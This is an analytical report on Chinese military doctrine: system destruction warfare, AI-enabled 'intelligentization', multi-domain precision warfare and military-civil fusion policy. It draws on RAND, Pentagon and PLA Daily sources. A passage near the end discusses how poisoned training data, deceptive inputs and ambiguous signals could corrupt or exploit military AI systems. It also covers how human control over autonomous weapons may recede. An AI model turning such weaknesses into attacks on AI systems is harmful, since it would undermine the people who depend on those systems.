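# Intelligentization, System Destruction Warfare and Military-Civil Fusion in China's Military

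## War as a contest between systems: the PLA texts behind the theory

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and includes all of China's military services. Joel Wuthnow (2026) writes in *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, a US National Defense University briefing, that PLA officers swear their oath to the Party rather than the nation and that the high command is a Party organ. Since the late 1990s, PLA theorists have described modern war as a contest between systems. In their account, each side links its sensors, headquarters, weapons and supply into one system, and a side loses when its system stops working, even if most of its soldiers and weapons survive. Since the late 2010s, the PLA has also expected artificial intelligence (AI) to change how this contest is fought, and the Chinese state has drawn up plans to bring civilian AI into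 the military under its military-civil fusion policy.

### Three stages of military development

PLA writers divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization equips forces with engines, armour, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them through networks, sensors and precision weapons. Intelligentization, which the PLA expects next, builds AI into reconnaissance, command, strike and support.

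The PLA was preparing for intelligentization before it had finished mechanization. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, a defence white paper published by the State Council Information Office in 2019, announced that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese word is *zhinenghua*, which the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates as "intelligentized". The white paper also conceded that the PLA had yet to finish mechanization, urgently needed better informatization and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It set targets of broadly completing mechanization by 2020, basically completing modernization by 2035 and having "world-class forces" by mid-century.

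Official commitment has since grown firmer. The PLA's National Defense University revised its strategy textbook in 2020, and the editors gave the shift from informatization to intelligentization as one reason, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. In March 2026 China's legislature adopted a five-year plan for 2026–30 that prioritizes the same shift, as Nishanth P (2026) reported in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*. But the theory of war that AI is supposed to fit into is older than any of these documents.

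### Engstrom's study and its limits

American military writers most often rely on Jeffrey Engstrom's account in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a study that the US research organization RAND produced for US Pacific Command. Engstrom read Chinese military newspapers, journal articles, white papers and books, including textbooks used to train future senior officers. The PLA's leading publishing houses issued many of these works, and many of the authors and editors had become generals or held senior commands. Engstrom collected the systems that Chinese authors named, compared their descriptions and assembled a composite, citing a source for each component so that readers could trace it.

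The composite is probably more consistent than the literature behind it. Of the several Chinese words for "system", *tixi* usually means a large system made up of smaller ones, and *xitong* a single system with a specific function. But Engstrom found authors using both words for the same thing, once within a single book. They also disagreed about how many main systems make up a campaign force, with some counting four and others as many as seven.

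Engstrom had access only to what the PLA published, and he warned that it might not publish its most sensitive advances. He also called many of the systems "aspirational", because Chinese authors were describing a force they wanted. For instance, they listed early-warning satellites among the PLA's means of reconnaissance, although the PLA did not yet have that capability. Engstrom was also unsure about less visible requirements, such as a network robust enough to connect everything and commanders able to run it.

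The China Aerospace Studies Institute cautions in *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* that *Science of Military Strategy*, the best-known PLA textbook, is "not a bible" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge. Engstrom's sources are good evidence of what PLA officers are taught to aim for, but much weaker evidence of what a Chinese commander would or could do in a war.

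### What the PLA took from Iraq and Kosovo

The theory grew out of other countries' wars, as China has not fought a war of its own since 1979. Before the 1991 Gulf War, PLA analysts wrongly assumed that air power could not quickly defeat a larger army fighting close to its own bases, as Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues (2023) recount in *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare*. An American-led coalition then bombed Iraq for 38 days and followed with a ground campaign that took four. According to a 1999 Chinese military dictionary, the bombing cut the strength of the Iraqi army by about half and destroyed 80 percent of its command network and 90 percent of its logistics network.

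Kosovo was the clearer case, because NATO defeated Yugoslavia from the air in 1999 while the Yugoslav army survived relatively intact. In Engstrom's reading, PLA theorists concluded that a belligerent could win without first annihilating the enemy's forces in the field, provided it stopped those forces from functioning together. This broke sharply with the doctrine of annihilation that the PLA had refined since 1927. The massed troops it had relied on to win now looked like an easy target.

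PLA teachers also noticed that American forces were striking faster. In a 2013 textbook, Ma Ping and Yang Gongkun listed how long those forces took to get from detecting a target to striking it: three days in the Gulf War, 101 minutes in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 12 minutes in Iraq in 2003 and about three minutes in Libya in 2011. These were very different wars and the comparison is rough, but it shows that the editors attributed American strength as much to the links between sensor, headquarters and weapon as to the weapons themselves.

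Iraq and Yugoslavia were far weaker than the forces attacking them, and neither could do much damage to the attackers' networks. Neither condition would hold in a war between China and the United States. Wuthnow says explicitly that the method assumes the attacker's own system keeps functioning.

### Systems confrontation and system destruction warfare

The basic unit of the theory is the operational system (作战体系), the set of forces the PLA assembles for a particular campaign. Some parts, such as reconnaissance and the higher command, exist in peacetime, but the PLA assembles the full system only when a campaign is likely. A large war would need several such systems. For a blockade of Taiwan, Engstrom expected the PLA to activate one operational system for the blockade and others for air defence, firepower strikes and information operations.

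The PLA describes modern war as *systems confrontation* (体系对抗), in which opposing operational systems fight each other, rather than army fighting army or ship fighting ship as in the past. They fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in people's minds. In the twentieth century, a force might win by dominating one or two of these domains. PLA authors now call for dominance in all of them and treat control of information as the precondition for dominating the others.

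*System destruction warfare* (体系破击战) is the PLA's theory of how to win such a war. The attacker paralyses the functions of the enemy's operational system, through physical strikes or means such as jamming and cyberattack, until the enemy loses the will and the ability to resist. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, which Cozad and colleagues quote, says planners should view the enemy as an organic whole and hit its vital points precisely, so that failure spreads along the connections. Cozad and colleagues found the same ideas in the 2020 edition.

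Engstrom's composite divides an operational system into five component systems.

| Component system | What it does | Main parts in PLA writings |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Directs the force | Command organization, command posts, command information system |
| Firepower strike | Hits targets and defends against air attack | Air, space, missile, maritime and land forces |
| Information confrontation | Attacks the enemy's electronics, networks and morale, and protects its own side's | Information attack, information defence |
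| Reconnaissance intelligence | Finds and tracks targets | Sensors in space, near space, the air, at sea and on the ground |
| Support | Keeps the other four running | Mapping, weather and engineering services, logistics, equipment, information support |

Authors who count four systems merge firepower strike with information confrontation. Engstrom found that the competing schemes cover essentially the same functions.

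### Four kinds of target

Engstrom identified four kinds of target in the literature and listed them in rough order of importance, warning that PLA authors still disagreed about the order. Before choosing targets, planners are supposed to work out how much each part of the enemy's system affects the rest, and so where the bottlenecks are.

1. **Information flow.** The attacker cuts data links and disables key network sites, above all those that serve the command organization. Subsystems then become "information isolated": a missile battery may be undamaged and have nothing to shoot at, because no one can tell it where the target is.

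2. **Essential elements.** These are the capabilities the system cannot do without. PLA authors say little about what they are in an enemy's force. Engstrom inferred a list from their accounts of the PLA's own: command and control, reconnaissance, firepower, information confrontation, manoeuvre, protection and support.

3. **Operational architecture.** Here the attacker goes after the physical nodes that house those capabilities, such as the sites that make up a command network or a firepower network. Engstrom noted the cost. The nodes lie scattered across a wide battlefield, and destroying enough of them could take a great many successful precision strikes.

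4. **Time sequence and tempo.** PLA authors hold that every operational system runs through a repeating cycle of "reconnaissance-control-attack-evaluation". Sensors find a target, a headquarters chooses a weapon and gives the order, the weapon fires, and someone checks the result before the next round begins. The attacker tries to break the cycle at an awkward moment.

In Engstrom's example of a broken cycle, the attacker destroys a weapon just before its order to fire arrives. The headquarters must notice the loss, find a substitute and start a new cycle for it. If one cycle takes about three minutes, Ma and Yang's figure for Libya, starting over after the last step fails roughly doubles the delay, not counting the time taken to notice the loss. A mobile target may have moved by then. To upset the enemy's tempo more broadly, PLA authors recommend surprise, for instance by pulling back from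 an assault so that the attacker finds nothing to engage.

The categories overlap, since a single strike on a headquarters could serve all four. They are more useful to a planner as questions to ask than as a way to sort targets.

### An illustration: four sensors, one hub, five launchers

PLA authors write that parts working together have a combined effect greater than their sum (1 + 1 > 2), but that severe damage to a subsystem can make the combined effect of the same parts less than their sum (1 + 1 < 2). The example below uses invented, simplified numbers to show how both can be true of one force.

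Suppose four sensors report to one command hub, which can order any of five launchers to fire. Each sensor can then guide each launcher, making 4 × 5 = 20 sensor-to-launcher chains.

| State of the force | Sensor-to-launcher chains |
|---|---|
| Everything works | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| One launcher lost | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| One sensor lost | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| The only hub lost | 0 |
| Second hub added, then one hub lost | 4 × 5 = 20 |

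Without a hub, the nine sensors and launchers form no chains. Adding the hub creates twenty, and a fifth sensor would add five more because it could guide every launcher. A new part gains value from everything it connects to, which is what 1 + 1 > 2 means. If the hub is lost, nine of the ten pieces still work, but 1 + 1 < 2 because the force can do far less than that count suggests.

An attacker needs five hits on launchers or four on sensors to cut every path from sensor to launcher, but only one on the hub. If a second hub has its own links to every sensor and launcher, the attacker must find and hit both hubs.

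Real forces are less brittle than this. Some launchers have their own radars, and crews can act on standing orders when the link fails. A spare hub helps only if its staff have current information and the authority to take over. Without that authority, an army with redundant networks can still depend on a single place for decisions. This may apply to the PLA, whose command culture Wuthnow describes as one of micromanagement from the centre and decisions by consensus.

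The arithmetic may also help explain the theory's appeal to the PLA. Cozad and colleagues, who finished their research in December 2021, found that the PLA saw itself as the weaker side in the overall military balance. If it could not expect to win platform against platform, it had good reason to look for the hub of its opponent's system.

### How the US Army reads the concept now

In June 2025 the intelligence staff of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command published Kevin Freese's *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, a guide to imitating the concept in exercises. It turns Engstrom's five component systems into a target list. At the strategic level, the list includes national command centres, satellite communications, and airports and seaports in the United States. At the tactical level, it includes radios, fire-direction radars and the vehicles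 that carry a unit's supplies.

Freese expects the PLA to attack command and control first, then high-technology weapons, then support, and finally morale. Engstrom puts information flow first. In practice the two orders may differ little, because the data links that matter most in Engstrom's sources are those leading to the command organization. The two accounts differ more on what happens after paralysis. Freese expects the PLA to surround isolated formations and annihilate them, whereas Engstrom stresses that victory does not depend on annihilation. The accounts are compatible if destruction is a second step after paralysis, and Freese, who trains ground troops, has good reason to emphasize that step.

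For exercises, Freese recommends that the units playing the enemy prioritize key nodes over seizing ground. They should first target the opposing commander's thinking by withholding accurate information and feeding in false reports. Then they should blind sensors, disrupt communications, strike the most sophisticated equipment with long-range precision weapons, and overwhelm what remains with drone swarms and massed fire. Freese thinks American soldiers will find much of this familiar because their own doctrine teaches them to disintegrate and isolate an enemy as well as destroy it. The article does not mention AI.

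This adds less to the evidence for Engstrom's reading than a second independent study would. Freese cites Engstrom for the concept's origins, and Wuthnow's June 2026 briefing reproduces the five component systems and the four kinds of target directly from the 2018 study. Engstrom also co-wrote the 2023 RAND study. But Freese also cites PLA textbooks in translation, and the 2023 study draws on Chinese works that the 2018 study did not use, so the reading has more than one source of support.

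### Refinement or revolution

Engstrom expected the theory to change slowly, with "further refinements, rather than revolutionary changes" in the near future. Chinese authors had so far added to their framework rather than replacing it, fitting each newly recognized function into the existing systems. He also thought the PLA, which admitted that it was not yet fully mechanized, would hesitate to attempt a risky technological leap. He compared new technologies with the aeroplane, which forced armies to acquire anti-aircraft missiles, and expected the PLA to add new weapons and the defences against them to its operational system in the same way.

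The evidence since then mostly supports his view. Cozad and colleagues described the PLA as gradually adjusting how it applied its concepts, without major shifts. According to another RAND paper, China's hopes for military AI would depend largely on combining the technology with existing system-of-systems concepts. In his briefing, Wuthnow presents multi-domain precision warfare, the newer concept in which AI helps networked forces find weak points, alongside the 2018 framework, not in place of it. On this view, the PLA would use AI software in the attack cycle to pick out targets or match them to launchers, and the computers running that software would become nodes to defend and to strike.

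## What AI is meant to add: Pentagon reports and recent PLA writings

The China Military Power Report, an annual unclassified report to Congress, sets out how the Pentagon thinks the PLA will use AI. The Department of War published the 25th edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, on 23 December 2025. The report calls multi-domain precision warfare (MDPW) the PLA's core operational concept.

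Multi-Domain Precision Warfare (MDPW) depends on a command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (C4ISR) network that would link forces from every service under a centralized command. Commanders would use big data and AI to analyze sensor data and find weak points in the US operational system, then attack those points with weapons from several domains at once.

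The aim is the same as in system destruction warfare, and AI is supposed to help find the key targets. In the earlier example of four sensors, five launchers and one hub, the attacker already knew which piece was the hub. An American force in the Pacific would have far more pieces, many of them moving. One headquarters could also hand its work to another overnight, and an analyst who took a day to notice would send the missile to the wrong building.

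### Between secret guidelines and joint doctrine

According to the Pentagon, PLA writings began to discuss MDPW in 2021. The Pentagon places the concept between two kinds of document. The higher kind is the secret military strategic guidelines, in which the Central Military Commission, China's high command, sets out what threats to prepare for and what to build. The commission revised the guidelines in 2019 and probably began another revision in late 2022, which the Pentagon expects to bring only minor changes.

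Joint doctrine, the binding rules for operations and training, sits below MDPW. Its main text is a trial *Joint Operations Outline* from November 2020, and the previous generation of doctrine dated from 1999. PLA leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine as they learn. A mid-level concept like MDPW may be easier to change. The Pentagon expects the PLA to develop further concepts under MDPW and test them in simulations, war games and exercises.

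Much of the Pentagon's account of MDPW is inference. It says the concept is "likely" meant to connect guidelines and doctrine. Outsiders cannot easily check the account because it names none of the PLA writings behind it and does not give the concept's Chinese name, although it gives the Chinese for other terms, such as "national total war". The Pentagon also has an interest in how Congress sees China, since Congress approves its budget.

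Omissions from the 2025 edition mean little because, as Erickson (2025) noted in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, it concentrates on new developments and does not repeat earlier years' analysis. It also mostly describes 2024, so its coverage of AI is dated.

The Pentagon describes intelligentized warfare more cautiously than MDPW. It reports that the PLA was still developing the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for it, and was experimenting with AI throughout 2024. The PLA was investing in unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. It was also studying how both sides used AI and drones in Ukraine. The PLA may therefore have adopted MDPW, a core concept that relies on AI, before working out how to fight with AI.

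### An unsettled name

Wuthnow's June 2026 slides use two English names for one concept. Wuthnow writes on the core concepts slide that the PLA is developing "multi-domain integrated joint ops", an idea related to system destruction warfare. These operations combine precision strike with big data and AI to assess and target an adversary's operational systems. The slide on weapons instead uses "multi-domain precision warfare", which a backup slide calls a new core operational concept.

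The two descriptions are so similar that they probably refer to the same idea. The PLA may have changed the name and Wuthnow may have updated only some of his slides, but he does not explain the difference. The most useful recent Chinese article on the subject uses neither name. MDPW is best read as the Pentagon's label for the concept until someone ties it to a particular PLA text.

### Three changes in the operational system

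That article is China Military Online's *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the features of the operational system's intelligentized evolution"). Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng wrote it for *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, which published it on 12 November 2026. It is a theoretical essay, so it shows what PLA writers may argue in print but is weak evidence of what the PLA has decided.

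The authors describe three changes that AI brings to an operational system. They do not match these changes to parts of the system, so the matches in the last column are inferred from the functions they mention.

| Change | Old arrangement | New arrangement | Parts most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability to evolving capability | A force's strength is largely settled before the fighting starts | New data, algorithms and simulations keep improving it | Reconnaissance intelligence, support |
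| Central control to delegated rules | Reports climb a command tree and orders come back down | Units and machines decide for themselves within common rules | Command |
| Human control to human-machine symbiosis | People approve each step | Machines process data and take on dangerous tasks, while people judge strategy, risk and ethics | Command, reconnaissance intelligence, firepower strike |

The authors discuss information confrontation, the remaining part of Engstrom's composite, mainly as something an enemy could do to their own networks and data.

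In their discussion of evolving capability, Sheng, Liang and Song argue that the longer a war lasts, the further the side that learns faster will pull ahead. This fits poorly with the Pentagon's view that the PLA aims to keep any war short, because in a short war a force fights mostly with what its software learned beforehand. Sheng, Liang and Song list real combat, training, exercises and experiments as sources of data for that learning, but the PLA has had no combat in decades.

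The three authors also expect the operational system to change in stages. In the first, the PLA adds AI to individual links without changing the overall structure, and uses the time to gather data, test the technology and build trust between people and machines. Once AI use passes a critical point, the structure becomes flatter, with partial autonomy and groupings that cut across domains. In the last stage, the system senses, decides, coordinates and adapts largely by itself. The authors give no dates and do not say which stage the PLA has reached.

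Engstrom forecast refinement rather than revolution, which fits the first stage well. The second stage would prove him wrong, since it replaces the command structure that AI was supposed to improve. Not all Chinese scholars expect such a break. Jia and Wang (2020), two civilian academics in Beijing, studied AI's effect on warfare in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*. They described AI as a tool for processing data by explicit rules and expected it to produce a better form of informatized war, fought with smarter units.

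### Human control

Sheng, Liang and Song describe people gradually stepping back. At first, a person is "in the loop" and approves each action. Later, the person is "on the loop", supervising and intervening when necessary. Eventually, people may be "out of the loop" while the machines adapt by themselves. Yet the three writers also insist that humans must keep final control.

Both can be true only if "control" means writing the rules and keeping the power to stop the system. A person outside the loop cannot refuse a particular shot. The authors seem to accept this, since they expect people to become rule designers and final arbiters and argue that more autonomous systems need more human constraint and supervision.

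Other official statements are firmer but less specific. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a 3 December article on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms, says that algorithms are good at fast calculation and pattern recognition, but that human judgement in war is irreplaceable and people bear ultimate responsibility. In March, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. But he was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and criticism of a rival does not bind the PLA. China has been more definite about nuclear weapons. The Pentagon notes that China has affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them, though it found China otherwise unwilling to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

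### Central command and delegated decisions

The Pentagon describes MDPW as centrally commanded. Sheng, Liang and Song think a command tree is too slow for intelligentized war. They want commanders to concentrate on setting common rules of engagement, limits of authority and rules for cooperation. Large numbers of "micro-decision centres" would then sense, judge, decide and act within those rules.

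These accounts can be reconciled, because the centre can write the rules for delegated decisions. For example, a theatre headquarters might allow launchers to fire at any air-defence radar inside a certain area but at nothing near a port. Each launcher's software would then choose which radar to attack. Under American mission command, which Wuthnow counts as a US advantage, a commander sets the goal and leaves subordinates to work out how to reach it. Delegating by rule requires much less trust in junior officers, so it may suit the PLA, which tends to micromanage.

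Jia and Wang expected AI to push forces at the campaign and tactical levels towards decentralized networks, which they argued would be more flexible and harder to destroy. Leaders in Beijing could still make the strategic decisions.

Part of the tension remains, though, because concentrating weapons from several services on one weak point requires someone with an overall view of the battle and working links to all of them. A launcher following its rules can keep fighting after the enemy cuts its link, which is an advantage against an opponent who also attacks information flow. But without that link, it may not receive word that another unit has already destroyed the target or that the two governments have agreed to a ceasefire.

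Rules also cover only what their authors foresaw. In June 2026, PLA Daily's *辩证看待精确指挥*, on "precise command", similarly warned against pursuing precision in AI-aided command mechanically or as an absolute, although new technology had made the idea popular.

### Faster attacks, more exposed systems

AI could speed up the PLA's attack cycle by picking targets out of satellite images, proposing plans or matching weapons to targets. It also gives the enemy new ways to attack the PLA's own system. Sheng, Liang and Song write that poisoned data can corrupt a model, cyberattacks can paralyse command links, and deceptive inputs can mislead automated sensors. Because the system's parts act on one another's outputs, the failure of one node can spread quickly and bring down the whole system, which is what system destruction warfare is meant to do to an enemy.

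PLA writers have known about the problem since at least 2020, when a contributor to PLA Daily warned that algorithms built on big data were vulnerable to poisoned data, and that human supervision might weaken or disappear as AI moved from tactics into strategy.

The 2026 article proposes that the PLA defend its system by spreading it across a mesh, so that no single node is indispensable. As further defences, it proposes turning sensing, decision and strike functions into modules that many platforms can share, and using AI to spot and isolate faults.

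A mesh protects well against the loss of individual nodes but much less well against a fault they all share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a one-in-ten chance of disabling each of five control nodes, independently of the others. All five would fail together once in 100,000 attacks (0.1⁵). If all five instead run the same model, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy has poisoned it, the chance that all five go wrong together is one in ten. Shared modules may make this worse, since the same faulty module would serve many platforms.

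The paper also warns of the "black box" problem. Even developers cannot fully see how an AI system reaches its decisions, so the PLA might not notice a misjudgement, find its cause or establish who was responsible. The paper calls for stability tests before any system enters service, decisions that people can trace, and points in the chain where a person checks the result. It also recommends that a system hand the decision to a human when it has low confidence in its output.

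The handover would catch some errors, but a poisoned model can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. An enemy could also exploit the safeguard by feeding the system ambiguous signals to trigger repeated handovers. These would disrupt the PLA's own tempo, the fourth kind of target on Engstrom's list.

The third risk is an arms race and loss of control. The authors fear that highly autonomous offensive weapons could make wars easier to start and misjudgements more likely, and they call for international limits. Chinese writers have disagreed about how serious this risk is. In 2020 Jia and Wang argued that AI would strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability. The *PLA Daily* contributor, writing the same year, feared that shorter decision times would tempt states to strike first.

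### Technology without organization

Some PLA writers doubt that better AI would win wars even if it worked as intended. *军规先于算法* (roughly, "military rules come before algorithms"), published in PLA Daily on 1 October 2026, argues that a technical advantage does not turn into combat capability by itself. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through new organization, tactics and command.

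Three weeks later the same newspaper published another article on the subject. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. This is compatible with the October 1 article's argument that an army may gain little from technology until it changes. But the October 1 article suggests starting with organization and training, while Engels's remark might lead a reader to buy the technology first and expect reform to follow.

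RAND's analysts lean towards the first view. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) treats integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization.

### What the PLA has fielded

Progress is clearest in reconnaissance. The Pentagon counted more than 359 Chinese intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. The same report also gives a total of more than 500 after 67 launches in 2024. The larger figure is probably based on a broader count, since 359 plus 67 is only 426. Civilian bodies also use some of these satellites.

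China now also has the early-warning satellites it lacked when Engstrom wrote. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile launch within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command centre in three to four minutes.

In April 2024 the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force, the core of its information warfare forces since 2016, and created an Information Support Force directly under the Central Military Commission. The new force runs the PLA's information networks and communications and supplies intelligence to the theatre commands, which direct joint operations in each region. The Pentagon thought the PLA's cyber and related forces were probably still dealing with organizational problems after the change.

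Joint exercises have become more ambitious. The Eastern Theater Command's joint operations centre led two large exercises around Taiwan in 2024, Joint Sword 2024A in May and 2024B in October. The second tested command across services and domains, and a Rocket Force drone unit provided reconnaissance for the first time in an exercise aimed at Taiwan. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) records that another exercise, Justice Mission 2025, began on 29 December 2025. These exercises give headquarters real practice, but not against an enemy trying to destroy the PLA's network.

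The Pentagon judges that PLA strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles from the Chinese mainland. In a missile and air campaign against Taiwan, however, it expects the PLA to have difficulty coordinating strikes by several services and assessing damage quickly enough to recommend a second strike. Damage assessment, the last step of the attack cycle, is the weakest step, and more satellites would improve it only if the services shared the data they collected.

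Senior officers' limited joint experience is a further problem. Wuthnow found that only 56 percent of the PLA's senior officers in 2021 had held a "joint" post in the previous decade, even counting jobs at military universities. Only 18 percent had served in both a theatre command and a department of the Central Military Commission. Since then, corruption investigations have removed senior leaders in every theatre command. The Pentagon still concluded that the PLA was advancing towards its 2027 goals. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, considered this combination of progress and disruption the main theme of the Pentagon's report.

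There is less evidence of AI in service. The Pentagon found that the AI features Chinese firms advertised in 2024 were either hopes for the future or modest tools for narrow jobs. Several unmanned systems marketed as using AI still generally needed people to enter fixed targets beforehand, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions. PLA Daily's *“战争之神”需要一双“智能眼”* (2026) gives an example from November 2026 of a gun-calibrating robot that an army regiment used in a live-fire exercise at an altitude of over 5,000 metres. The robot is useful and clearly belongs to the first of Sheng, Liang and Song's stages.

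*The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, judged that China could not soon overcome the American lead in military AI, partly because of US technology restrictions. It added that the PLA could compensate by concentrating on particular fields or combining existing equipment with new tactics. The Pentagon reported that China's language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024, and credited this progress to companies and universities.

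## The 2017 AI plan and military-civil fusion on paper

The PLA's hopes for AI depend partly on getting the work of civilian companies and universities into military systems. The best-known state document on the subject is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. China specialists translated it for DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017).

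Most of the plan concerns the economy. It sets goals for three dates, with targets for the size of the AI industry and related industries.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
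| 2030 | Lead the world overall and become its primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

The core industry would have to grow by about 21 percent a year to get from its 2020 target to its 2030 target. Defence appears in the 2025 and 2030 goals only as one of several fields that should make wide use of AI, and the goals include no military target.

### The paragraph on the military

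Military-civil fusion is the fourth of the plan's six main tasks. It takes up a single paragraph, about 280 of the roughly 21,000 characters in the Chinese original, or a little over 1 percent. In that paragraph, the State Council calls for:

- research on basic AI theory and common technologies, planned with military and civilian sharing in mind;
- regular coordination among research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry;
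- technology transfer in both directions, with AI strongly supporting command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment, and defence AI finding civilian uses;
- a role for strong civilian research teams in major defence AI projects, and rapid adoption of AI in defence innovation;
- common technical standards, and open sharing of research platforms and bases.

The English translation is hard to follow here because it renders wargaming (军事推演) as "military deduction" and omits the instruction to plan research around sharing. Of the three military uses in the paragraph, command decisions and wargaming would mainly serve the command part of an operational system, while defence equipment could belong to any part.

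The paragraph uses mild verbs (promote, guide, encourage), contains no budget or deadline, and does not oblige any company to do anything. The State Council addressed the plan to provincial governments and its own ministries, and made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for carrying it out. The chapter on organization names no military body. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, not the State Council, so the plan is better read as instructions for civilian ministries to help the military than as a military AI programme.

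Still, the PLA could gain more than the character count suggests. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council makes military-civil fusion part of a basic principle and calls for all kinds of AI platforms to be open to military use. It also lists research on self-piloting drones and ships, which would interest a navy even if the plan didn't mention fusion.

### From civil-military integration to fusion

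Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry, talent and infrastructure so that each can draw on the other. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) trace its roots to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced *civil-military integration* (军民结合). Under that policy, state-owned arms makers produced civilian goods to help the economy and become more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the fusion policy in 2007. McFaul and colleagues identify two military aims in the current policy: to give the PLA access to civilian technology, and to make the defence industry more competitive by letting civilian suppliers in.

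Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* dates the creation of the Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion to January 2017, six months before the AI plan. Xi chaired it, and the provinces set up their own commissions. In October 2017 the Party wrote the strategy into its charter.

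Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai (2021) suggest that all this attention may reflect frustration more than success. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a brief for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they argue that Xi raised the policy's status because decades of earlier reform had stalled. State-owned groups still dominated the arms business and remained largely cut off from China's commercial technology sector.

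Much of the work fell to local governments, whose programmes Kania and Laskai found inconsistent. Tianjin's 2018 programme, one of the most detailed, stressed self-sufficiency and ways to reduce the effect of foreign export controls, according to CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*.

### Five channels

If a university team writes software that recognizes ships in satellite images, the policy offers five channels that could help the software reach the PLA. The policy texts do not match these channels to parts of the operational system, so the matches below are inferences.

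The team might start in a shared laboratory. A 2017 special plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology reported that China had already built joint research institutes and dual-use technology bases, including in Beijing's Zhongguancun district and the city of Mianyang. In 2016 a national marine laboratory in Qingdao and the PLA Navy Submarine Academy set up a joint laboratory, whose members fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines. That work would support reconnaissance intelligence, as would the ship-recognition software. The internet company Baidu and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group had a joint laboratory that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Talent also moves through universities. Several hundred of them take military funding, teach military students, do defence research or run dedicated defence laboratories.

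If the team forms a company, it will need money. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 military-civil fusion funds set up since 2015, with a planned total of about 447 billion yuan ($68.5 billion). It is unclear how much of this reached new companies. Some funds apparently never spent all they raised or claimed more than they had, and some may have passed money back to the state-owned defence groups. Kania and Laskai saw early results in fields including drones and small satellites, so investment could strengthen reconnaissance and firepower strike.

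A company that develops or makes advanced weapons must then obtain a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate, and military work also brings secrecy requirements. About 1,000 private companies held the certificate in 2016. Foreign investment, even from Hong Kong or Macau, disqualified an applicant, which shut out many of China's leading technology firms unless officials made an exception. The ship-recognition company might not need the certificate to sell a tool for image analysts but probably would if its software guided a missile, so licensing matters most for firepower strike.

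Common standards let the software work with military equipment. If ten civilian products must each exchange data with ten military systems, engineers may have to build 100 separate connections. A common standard reduces this to 20 adaptations, one for each product and system. Common standards would help command and support most, since both depend on moving data between organizations.

Finally, the company has to find a buyer. Since 2015 the authorities have put more military tenders on public platforms, where firms without personal connections can see them and bid. These tenders could cover any part of the operational system, and their award notices make this the easiest channel for outsiders to check.

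### The disappearing term

The policy has continued since 2024, mostly under other names. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, adopted a resolution that included reforms to defence science, technology and industry. The Department of War said the reforms were meant to spur "military-civilian fusion", but noted that the resolution gave no details or timetable.

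The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, issued on 13 March 2026, does not contain the term "military-civil fusion", according to Ryan Martinson's *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026). It may still keep much of the policy's content. *Military-Civil Fusion in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a weak source because it is an unsigned, undated web page, describes provisions for shared civilian and defence standards, shared infrastructure and a "green channel" to speed civilian technology into military use. These provisions closely resemble what the State Council wanted for AI in 2017.

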